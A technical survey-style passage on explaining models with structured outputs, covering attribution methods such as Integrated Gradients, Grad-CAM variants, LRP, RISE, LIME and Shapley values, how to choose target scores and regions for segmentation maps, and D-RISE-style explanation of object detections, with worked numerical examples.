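# Explaining models whose outputs are structured: segmentation, object detection and generated text

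## Structured outputs, attribution and concepts

Attribution is the most common way of explaining what a neural network did with a particular input. It gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much that part contributed to some quantity the network computed. Most of the standard attribution methods date from 2015 to 2018 and were designed mainly for classifiers, which take a photograph or a document and return a short list of class scores. The user wants one of those scores explained.

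Many networks return structured outputs, meaning outputs with many connected parts. A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, an object detector returns a set of labelled boxes, and a language model writes a text in which each token (a word or a piece of a word) depends on the tokens before it. An attribution method explains a single number, called the target score, but a structured output has no obvious target score.

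### Three kinds of output

A segmentation model applies a classifier's last step at every pixel. A classifier predicts one distribution over classes per image, while a segmentation network typically produces a score for every pixel and every class (Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, 2020, *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*). An image of $w \times h$ pixels with $n$ classes therefore yields $w \times h \times n$ scores, or five million for a 500 by 500 image with 20 classes. The coloured label map that users see shows only the highest-scoring class at each pixel.

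*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector's output as $N \times (n + 4)$ numbers, since each of the $N$ boxes has a score for each of the $n$ classes and four coordinates for its position. With 100 boxes and 80 classes, that makes 8,400 numbers. The scores and coordinates do not share a unit, because a score measures how strongly the network favours a label and a coordinate measures where a box lies.

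A language model returns one probability for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, and then does so again at the next step. At each step the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. The tokens already generated at a given step are the prefix. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is a product over steps:

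$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A generated token is an output at one step and an input at every later one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, identifies this as the source of the problem with applying classifier methods to text. An ordinary segmentation model does not use the label it predicts for one pixel as an input when predicting the label for another.

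### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

Before it arrives at probabilities, a network of this kind computes a raw score for each class or token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit rises from 1 to 3, the first class's probability drops to 0.26, even though its logit is still 2. An input that affects only the second class's logit therefore has no influence on the first class's logit but a large influence on its probability. An analyst who switches from explaining the logit to explaining the probability can thus get a different explanation of the same prediction.

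The log-probability, $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, also depends on the other classes. It is useful for text because it turns the product above into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, which add up to −1.02, and the middle token contributes most of that total.

### The main attribution methods

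The simplest method takes the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the target score $f$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly. Plotted over an image, the gradient makes a saliency map. The method takes little compute because standard software computes the gradient for all inputs in one backward pass through the network. However, the gradient only describes how the score behaves very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this is a problem with the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the increase.

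Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image or, for a text model, all-zero vectors in place of the token vectors.

Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the gradient for input $i$ at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along that line. The attribution is the average of this gradient, multiplied by the distance the input travels from its baseline value:

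$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the input receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole rise. The same accounting works for any number of inputs, and its name is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the rate at which $f$ changes along the line is the sum of the per-input terms. Integrating that rate from one end to the other gives the total change. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

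Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each input. From a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 1 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ no longer changes along the path. The attributions sum to 1 in both cases. Their survey, which covers all the families described here, concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions such as the choice of baseline, and that a heatmap means little unless those assumptions are stated.

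Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks and scores the cells of an inner layer instead of pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that each respond to one kind of pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the target score over each grid's $Z$ cells to get a weight, add up the grids with those weights, and set negative values to zero:

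$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the classifiers they mostly used, and its values do not add up to the score. But it is quick to compute, and they pointed out early on that $f$ can be any differentiable quantity, such as the score for the words of an image caption.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the target score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ splits it among the neurons $i$ below in proportion to what each contributed, $z_{ij}$:

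$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{h} z_{hj}} R_j$$

A neuron with relevance 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. If the contributions were 3 and −1, it passes back 9 and −3, and the negative share counts as evidence against the prediction. The total stays at 6 in both cases. The second case also shows a weakness of the rule. When contributions nearly cancel, their sum, which is the denominator, approaches zero and the shares become very large, so practical versions alter the rule, for instance by adding a small constant to the denominator. Bach and colleagues define the method by the conservation of relevance from layer to layer. Many different rules can satisfy this condition, so two relevance maps of the same prediction can disagree without either containing an error.

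All of these need access to the inside of the network. Random masking does not. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of an image $I$, run the model on what remains, and define the importance of pixel $\lambda$ as the average target score over the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right]$$

They draw the masks on a small grid and enlarge them with soft edges, because switching pixels off one by one can make the score change erratically and leaves far too many possible masks to sample. The method still takes a lot of computing time. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which uses it to check techniques that rely on the network's internals, needed 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid.

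A surrogate method also fits a simple model to the perturbed runs. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and switches random subsets off. It then fits a linear regression to the target scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. The paper mentions a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image.

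Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Switch the $d$ inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in the target score at the moment input $i$ arrives. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the inputs in $S$ present, this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and several Shapley methods share one linear form, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if absent. Within that form, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the attributions add up to the prediction, absent inputs get zero attribution, and an input's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. This uniqueness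 holds only for a fixed definition of "absent". Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ inputs, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs according to Sarpong and Commey, so in practice people estimate them by sampling.

The families disagree even on toy problems. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. Shapley values give one half to each input, because the score stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

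### What a concept adds

A heatmap may highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline. Concept methods address this by scoring concepts, which here are internal features that people can name, such as a single channel (one of the feature maps above) or a direction in a layer's activation space.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find such directions from examples. For the concept "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, record a layer's activations for both, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the dividing plane is the concept's direction. The sensitivity of a class logit $h$ to the concept is the derivative of $h$ along that direction, $\nabla h \cdot v$. This is one number for the whole concept,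 whereas a saliency map has one per pixel. They report the fraction of images in a class for which this number is positive.

Training on any set of pictures, even a random set, produces some direction. Researchers therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half. Dreyer and colleagues instead treat every channel as a concept, so they don't need to collect examples, but people must work out afterwards what each channel responds to.

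Both approaches still need a target score. The derivative above is of one class logit, and we can't say how much stripes matter without specifying which output they matter for.

### The influence table

In a footnote, Ribeiro and colleagues advise explaining each class separately when a model has multiple classes. This is good advice for a handful of classes, but it becomes impractical when a model has thousands or millions of outputs. A small example shows why. In a model with three inputs and four outputs, each input can influence each output, which makes 12 influences. The values below are invented.

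| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Sum | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Input B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Input C | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Three correct calculations rank the inputs differently. Explaining output 1 makes A the most important input. Explaining the sum of the outputs puts B first and gives C zero importance, because C raises output 2 exactly as much as it lowers output 3. Adding up the effects without their signs puts C first.

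*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) draws the same table as a network of weighted links between input and output tokens. For real models, the table is very large. The 500-by-500 image from earlier has 250,000 pixels and five million output scores, so its table has 1.25 trillion entries. The table for a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer has 200,000 entries from prompt to answer, plus 19,900 from earlier answer tokens to later ones.

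Methods also differ in how they fill the table. A single backward pass fills one column, which holds the influence of every input on one target score. A single masked run returns all the outputs at once, so it adds a little information to every column, and filling the whole table takes thousands of runs.

The analyst can choose one number to explain or summarise the table of attributions. These options overlap because the chosen number may itself be a sum of outputs. Dreyer and colleagues describe a segmentation heatmap as a weighted sum of separate explanations, one per output pixel, with a weight of zero for pixels that are not being explained. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result whether outputs are summed before attribution or their attributions are summed afterwards, provided the baseline or the definition of absence stays the same. With Grad-CAM, the order can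 change the result because the method discards negative values from each attribution before they are summed.

Any explanation of a structured output therefore depends on several decisions that a classifier's user could mostly leave alone. The first is the target score, which might be the logit of one pixel, the left edge of a box or the log-probability of a sentence. The second is which inputs can receive credit. When a language model summarises a report, the report is an obvious candidate, but the user's instructions and the model's own prefix also affect the computation. The third is which inputs to hold fixed, so that they keep their actual values in the computation and get no attribution. If the prefix is held fixed, the prompt gets credit only for what it adds to a sentence already half written. The fourth is how to combine the parts. If every pixel counts equally, a bus counts for more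 than a pedestrian because it covers more pixels, and if positive and negative contributions can cancel, an input like C disappears from the explanation.

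## Which number to explain in a segmentation map

People who question a segmentation usually have one part of it in mind. A radiologist asks why the model marked a patch of tissue as tumour, or an engineer asks why a strip of road came out as "car". That patch or strip is the request region, a set $M$ of output pixels whose prediction the user wants explained. Once the user has also picked a class $c$, the simplest target score adds up that class's logits $y^c_{ij}$ over the region:

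$$f = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}$$

This sum excludes the outputs at pixels outside $M$. Those pixels can still receive attribution as inputs, because a pixel's label usually depends on a wide area of the image around it.

### From Grad-CAM to Seg-Grad-CAM

Vinogradova and colleagues put this sum into Grad-CAM and named the result Seg-Grad-CAM. Each feature map $A^k$ now gets its weight from the gradient of the regional sum, averaged as before over the map's $Z$ cells:

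$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{uv}} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}$$

The rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. The region can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image, and in each case one backward pass is enough.

They demonstrated the method on a U-Net trained on street scenes. A U-Net has an encoder, which shrinks the image to a small grid of features called the bottleneck, and a decoder, which enlarges that grid back to full size. Skip connections carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. Heatmaps taken at the bottleneck were the most informative, while those from layers closer to the output looked increasingly like the class's logits. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) also reports uninformative maps from the last decoder layers of a U-Net that locates crack tips. However, the bottleneck's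 grid can be too coarse if the input image is small, and a map taken there leaves out whatever reaches the output through the skip connections.

### What averaging loses

Seg-Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which measures how much that map matters to the chosen region but not where in the image it matters. Suppose a feature map has two cells, left and right, both with an activation of 5. The model's output for the chosen region depends only on the right cell, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 on the left. The averaged weight is 0.5, and the heatmap shows 2.5 in both cells. If the user then chooses a region that depends only on the left cell, the gradients swap but their average stays at 0.5, so the heatmap does not change.

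Averaging can also hide opposing effects. With gradients of 1 and −1 the weight is zero and the feature map drops out of the explanation, although one cell raises the target score and the other lowers it. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, described this loss of sign and scale in classifiers. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

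$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. In the first example this gives 0 on the left and 5 on the right.

Losing positional information matters more in segmentation than in classification, since the user has asked about a particular place. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) therefore applies the cell-by-cell product to the regional sum and adds a pooling step, which replaces the gradients within a small window by their mean or maximum. A window of one cell gives HiResCAM, and mean pooling over the whole map gives Seg-Grad-CAM. In a comparison by eye on a few photographs and CT scans, its maps stayed closer to the chosen bird, car or organ than Seg-Grad-CAM's did, and looked more like those from RISE, a random-masking method that doesn't use gradients.

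Hasany and colleagues also hid everything outside the highlighted area and ran the model again. The maps were often so fine that too little of the image remained for the model to repeat its prediction. Max pooling kept more of the image and did better, but made the maps somewhat less precise.

Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, leave out the pooling and call their version Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM. For the cars in a street scene, Seg-Grad-CAM also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the street, while Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM highlighted only car pixels. The difference was larger for a wisdom tooth in a dental X-ray and a tumour in a kidney scan. They consider the tighter maps more accurate, but tightness is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model may use the street to recognise a car.

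Draelos and Carin's proof for the cell-by-cell product covers only classifiers whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. In these classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and each product of gradient and activation is exactly one term of that sum. The proof doesn't apply when the product is computed at a U-Net's bottleneck, because the decoder's nonlinear layers lie between the bottleneck and the output.

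Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, require the contributions to each output pixel to add up to that pixel's logit. Averaging, pooling and discarding negative values all break this rule. The plain product satisfies it only if a linear approximation describes the nonlinear layers well, which they argue is not generally true of U-Nets. The element-wise methods therefore show where the evidence is, but their values do not reliably measure how much it contributes.

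### Logits, probabilities and margins

Summed logits are only one possible score. A worked example for the MATLAB software, MathWorks' *Explore Semantic Segmentation Network Using Grad-CAM*, adds up softmax probabilities, and Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, average them over the region. The difference is easiest to see in a model with two classes, object and background. Such a model often has one logit $z$ per pixel and turns it into the probability of "object" with the sigmoid function:

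$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A pixel gets the label "object" when its logit is above zero. Suppose a request region has four pixels with logits 8, 8, 1 and 1. The predicted probability of "object", $p$, is 0.9997 for the first two pixels and only 0.73 for the others. A gradient method weights each pixel by the slope of the target score, which is how fast the score changes with that pixel's logit. The slope is 1 for the logit sum, $p(1-p)$ for the probability and $1-p$ for the log-probability. The last row of the table adds a pixel that the model labelled as background.

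| Pixel's logit | Slope of logit | Slope of probability | Slope of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

The logit sum weights all four pixels of the region equally. In the probability sum, an uncertain pixel counts almost 600 times as much as a confident one, and the two uncertain pixels together carry 99.8% of the weight. A heatmap of the probability sum therefore explains the uncertain pixels almost exclusively, and in practice these often lie along an object's edge. Dividing by four to get the mean probability doesn't change these proportions, because it scales every weight by the same factor.

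Masking methods show the same effect. Suppose that hiding part A of the image lowers both confident logits from 8 to 4, and hiding part B lowers both uncertain logits from 1 to −1. The logit sum falls by 8 for A and by 4 for B, which ranks A as more important. The summed probability falls by 0.04 for A and by 0.92 for B, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, because hiding A removes more of the evidence for the object, while only hiding B changes any pixel's label.

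Integrated Gradients reduces the contrast because it accounts for the score's entire change from the baseline. If all four logits are 0 at the baseline, the probability rises by 0.50 at each confident pixel and by 0.23 at each uncertain one.

Logits also have a weakness in models with several classes. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a logit heatmap can change when the prediction does not. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to make Grad-CAM produce misleading heatmaps. They altered an image classifier so that activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer raised all its logits equally. The predictions and the probability heatmaps did not change, but the logit heatmaps moved to the top left corner, whether the class being explained was soccer ball or maze.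 This was a deliberate manipulation, and they give no estimate of how often training produces something similar by accident.

A margin avoids both problems. It is the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of a rival class $r$, summed over the region:

$$f = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left( y^c_{ij} - y^r_{ij} \right)$$

The margin is one class's logit minus a rival's, so an amount added to every logit cancels out, and its slope does not shrink when the model is confident. Suppose a strip of road beside a tyre has a "car" logit of 3 and a "road" logit of 2. A smooth grey texture raises both logits by 2, and a shadow raises only the "car" logit, by 1.5. Explaining the "car" logit credits the texture more than the shadow, while explaining the margin credits only the shadow. The margin's explanation is more accurate, because the model would label the strip "road" without the shadow. However, the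 user has to choose the rival class, and a large region may border several. In a two-class sigmoid model, the single logit is already the margin between object and background, so the manipulation by Lerma and Lucas can't occur there.

The probability is closely related to the margin. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows that, for classifiers, a Grad-CAM map of the probability combines the differences between the class's logit map and the logit maps of rival classes. More likely rivals get more weight, and the whole map shrinks as the model becomes certain.

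Work on classifiers does not settle whether it is better to explain probabilities or logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities because training compares them, not the logits, with the correct answer. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities and integration-based methods with logits.

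Some results also change when there are many pixels. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores* found hardly any difference between maps of the probability and maps of its logarithm. This is expected for a single class score, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $1/p$, which disappears when the heatmap is rescaled. In a segmentation map every pixel has its own $p$, so rescaling does not remove the factor. In the table, the pixel at −4 counts for little in the probability but for more than any other pixel in the log-probability.

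### Choosing the region

Explaining a single pixel's score is the narrowest choice, but neighbouring pixels may have different explanations. Most users want an explanation for one object, which means explaining the score for the region it covers. The analyst may have to outline that region by hand, because an ordinary segmentation model gives two touching cars the same label and doesn't separate them.

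For a whole class, the analyst can use either the predicted mask or the true mask drawn by a human annotator. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels, and the model labels 90 of them "car", along with 20 pixels of road near the tyres. The heatmap for the predicted mask shows what led the model to predict "car" in all 110 pixels, including the road pixels, which make up 18% of the mask. The true mask leaves out the road and includes the 10 car pixels the model missed, so its heatmap shows what supports "car" where there really is one.

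To study the error, the analyst should explain the wrongly labelled pixels separately instead of using either mask. For the 20 wrong pixels, the analyst should make them the request region and explain the margin of "car" over "road". For the 10 missed pixels, the analyst should explain the margin of the label they received over "car". Probabilities would work badly here, because they have almost no slope at a pixel that the model missed by a wide margin. Rheude and colleagues warn that wrongly labelled pixels make heatmaps harder to interpret, which is another good reason to explain them separately.

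In MathWorks' example, the model makes this kind of error by labelling road near the tyres as car. MathWorks adds up the "car" probabilities over the entire image, and the heatmap highlights the middle of each car. MathWorks suggests that shadows and a blurred boundary between tyre and road may have caused the error. That may be right, but the heatmap can't confirm it because its target score covers every car in the image.

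Summing the logits over all pixels can also mislead. Vinogradova and colleagues explained "sky" over a whole street scene and found that the heatmap highlighted a tree most strongly. They suggest that trees may help the model to recognise sky. However, the sum includes the "sky" logits of the tree's own pixels, so the tree may stand out because it affects those logits. Summing only over the pixels predicted as sky would remove them.

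### Keeping the region fixed

The predicted mask depends on the input, so it can change when an explanation method alters the input and reruns the model. In the four-pixel example, the mean probability is 0.87. Hiding part B pushes the scores of the two uncertain pixels below zero, and they lose their "object" label. If the analyst keeps averaging over the original four pixels, the mean falls to 0.63, and B appears to support the object. If the analyst recomputes the mask, only the two confident pixels remain, and the mean rises to 0.9997. B then appears to be evidence against the object, even though hiding it removed half the object's predicted area. If the whole object disappears from the recomputed mask, there are no pixels left to average.

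The original mask should therefore be reused for every altered image. Gradient methods keep the mask fixed automatically, because it comes from a hard threshold and is a constant in the gradient calculation.

Another option is to let the labels change and compare them with the original ones, as Hasany and colleagues do when they adapt RISE to segmentation. They score each masked image by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the old and new labels divided by the sum of the two areas. Hiding part B lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.67, because only two of the four pixels keep the label "object". Hiding part A leaves it at 1, because logits of 4 still give that label. Dice therefore measures what the shape of the label depends on, and is unaffected by changes in confidence that don't flip a pixel.

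### What medical and driving studies explain

Recent applications mostly use summed logits, but they differ in the region and layer they use. Asare, Nguyen and Bagci trained a U-Net to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, and Taremi, Hashemi and colleagues segmented brain tumours in 3D MRI scans.

| Application | Score | Region | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps (Asare and colleagues) | Logit | Predicted mask | End of the decoder |
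| Brain tumours (Taremi and colleagues) | Logit | Whole 3D patch | Bottleneck and two decoder layers |
| Teeth, kidneys and cars (Rheude and colleagues) | Logit | Predicted mask | Usually the deepest |
| Street scenes (MathWorks) | Probability | Whole image | Several, mainly late ones |

Asare, Nguyen and Bagci (2025), in *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis*, report that their heatmaps lie on the polyps and take this as confirmation that the model relies on clinically relevant regions. The mathematics of their set-up does not support that conclusion. The last layer of their network computes each pixel's logit from the feature maps at that same pixel, as $y_{uv} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv} + b$. The gradient for feature map $k$ is then $w_k$ inside the mask and zero outside, so its average is $w_k |M| / Z$, where $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Putting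 this into the Grad-CAM formula gives

$$L_{uv} = \frac{|M|}{Z} \max(0,\; y_{uv} - b)$$

This is the model's logit map, shifted by a constant and rescaled. It would lie on the polyp even if the model had detected the polyp from an artefact elsewhere in the image.

In *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model*, Taremi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compute the target score for a class by summing its logits over a block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels (3D pixels), or about 2.1 million. One class is the cavity left by surgery, which averages 15 cubic centimetres, or about 15,000 voxels, so more than 99% of the terms in the score for a typical cavity come from tissue outside it. They conclude that the model focuses on diagnostically relevant tumour regions, but summing over only the predicted cavity would have been a more direct test for this class.

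Other medical work restricts the inputs instead. In *XAI-CLIP*, Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026) alter the image only inside an anatomical region that a vision-language model selects. They report up to 60% less computing time and a 44.6% improvement in Dice for explanations based on hiding parts of the image. The time saving is a clear benefit, but the better overlap is harder to interpret because tissue outside the region can't receive any attribution, even if the model depends on it.

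Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues applied Seg-Grad-CAM to a U-Net that labels road scenes captured by a camera with 25 colour bands. For the class "road marks", nearly every pixel appeared to contribute. Multiplying cell by cell produced a more sensible map, but they still did not trust the method to compare networks trained on 1, 3 and 25 bands, because the contributions did not add up to the logits. They examined the activations and weights of selected layers instead.

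## Explaining one detected object

When an explanation method hides part of an image, a segmentation model still outputs a logit for every pixel, so an analyst can compare the same pixel's logit before and after. This comparison is harder for a detected object because the detector may return different boxes. Suppose an engineer hides a bicycle's front wheel to find out why a detector drew a box around the cyclist. The detector may now return a narrower box, a box labelled "person", two boxes or none. The engineer has to decide which new box, if any, corresponds to the original before measuring how much the wheel mattered.

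A detector typically computes far more candidate boxes, called proposals, than users see. Each proposal has four coordinates and a probability for every class. Some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The detector drops proposals with low confidence and then applies non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first pick out promising regions and then classify them, and single-stage detectors such as YOLO, which predict boxes and classes together.

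The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If a 100-by-100-pixel box moves 25 pixels sideways, its IoU with the original is 0.6.

### How D-RISE scores a masked image

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which adapts random masking to detectors. The user supplies a target box and label. D-RISE encodes them as a detection vector containing the box corners $L_t$, an objectness $O_t$ of 1, and class probabilities $P_t$ that are 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others.

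As in RISE, the masks are enlarged random grids, here usually 16 by 16, in which each cell stays visible with probability one half. D-RISE runs the detector on each masked image. It then compares every proposal $d_j$ with the target $d_t$:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\| \, \|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities. The three factors are multiplied so that a proposal scores well only if it is in the right place, has the right label and looks like an object. The highest score among the proposals becomes the weight $w_i$ of mask $M_i$, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of all the masks:

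$$w_i = \max_j s(d_t, d_j), \qquad H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

Suppose one masked image yields two proposals. The first has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. The second has a higher class similarity (0.95) and objectness (0.9), but its IoU is only 0.5, so it scores 0.43. D-RISE weights the mask by the higher score, 0.504, and adds that weight to every pixel the mask left fully visible. Over thousands of masks, the pixels that tend to be visible when the detector still finds the target get the highest totals.

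Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100 GPU. One set of runs is enough to explain every object in the image, because the analyst can compare the same proposals with any number of targets.

The class factor can miss a drop in confidence because cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the probabilities, not their size. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.95, and so do 0.3 and 0.1. In YOLOv3, the objectness score can reflect the drop. For Faster R-CNN, which has no objectness score, D-RISE omits that factor, so a mask that halves every class probability may leave the score unchanged unless the list of probabilities includes one for "background".

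A square grid also suits some objects better than others. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the similarity score but replaces the grid with patches that follow the image's edges, at five scales from 150 to 2,400 patches. The paper's method, D-CLOSE, also divides each pixel's total by how often the pixel was visible, then multiplies and adds the maps from the five scales so that areas highlighted at several scales stand out. D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object, compared with 98.67 for D-RISE. For small objects, 28% of the heat fell inside the object's box, compared with 0.06% for D-RISE.

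One score in their component tests combines an insertion test, which adds pixels back in order of importance, with a deletion test, which removes them in that order. The new patches alone raised this score from 76.9 to 87.3. Adding the other two steps raised it only to 88.1, but increased the share of heat inside the box from 12% to 35%. Combining the scales therefore concentrated the maps on the object without making them much better at predicting what the detector depends on.

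### What detectors rely on

Petsiuk and colleagues applied D-RISE to detectors trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 labelled classes of everyday objects. The heatmaps often extended beyond the box, covering the ski poles for skis and the tap for a sink. The average map of all detected sinks had a bright area above the sink, which is how they discovered that COCO's labels leave out the tap. Inside the box, the detectors relied on a cat's face more than its body and on the upper part of a person, but on the whole body of a giraffe.

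To study an error, they made one map for the predicted box and another for the correct box, then subtracted one from the other. In one photograph an umbrella's handle had stretched the box, and in another the surroundings of a television had led the detector to label it "microwave".

Nobody knows the true reasons behind such detections, so Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a detector with a cue they had planted. They added a dot at a top corner of every box containing a fire hydrant or a stop sign and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On ordinary test images, its average precision for the two classes fell by 11% and 13% in relative terms. When they put the dot on empty background, the detector reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. When the detector mistook a real hydrant for a bottle, D-RISE highlighted the hydrant's bottle-like top. This is good evidence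 that the method can find a small, decisive cue, although few biases in real data are as compact as a dot.

D-RISE can also explain an object the detector missed, because the target doesn't have to be one of the detector's outputs. The analyst draws a box around the missed object, labels it and compares the proposals with this target. For an undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the detector has learned relevant features but loses the object later, for example in non-maximum suppression. D-RISE will produce a map for any box, though, even one drawn around empty sky. A map whose largest weight is 0.05 looks the same after rescaling as one whose largest weight is 0.9, so the analyst should also report the largest weight before rescaling.

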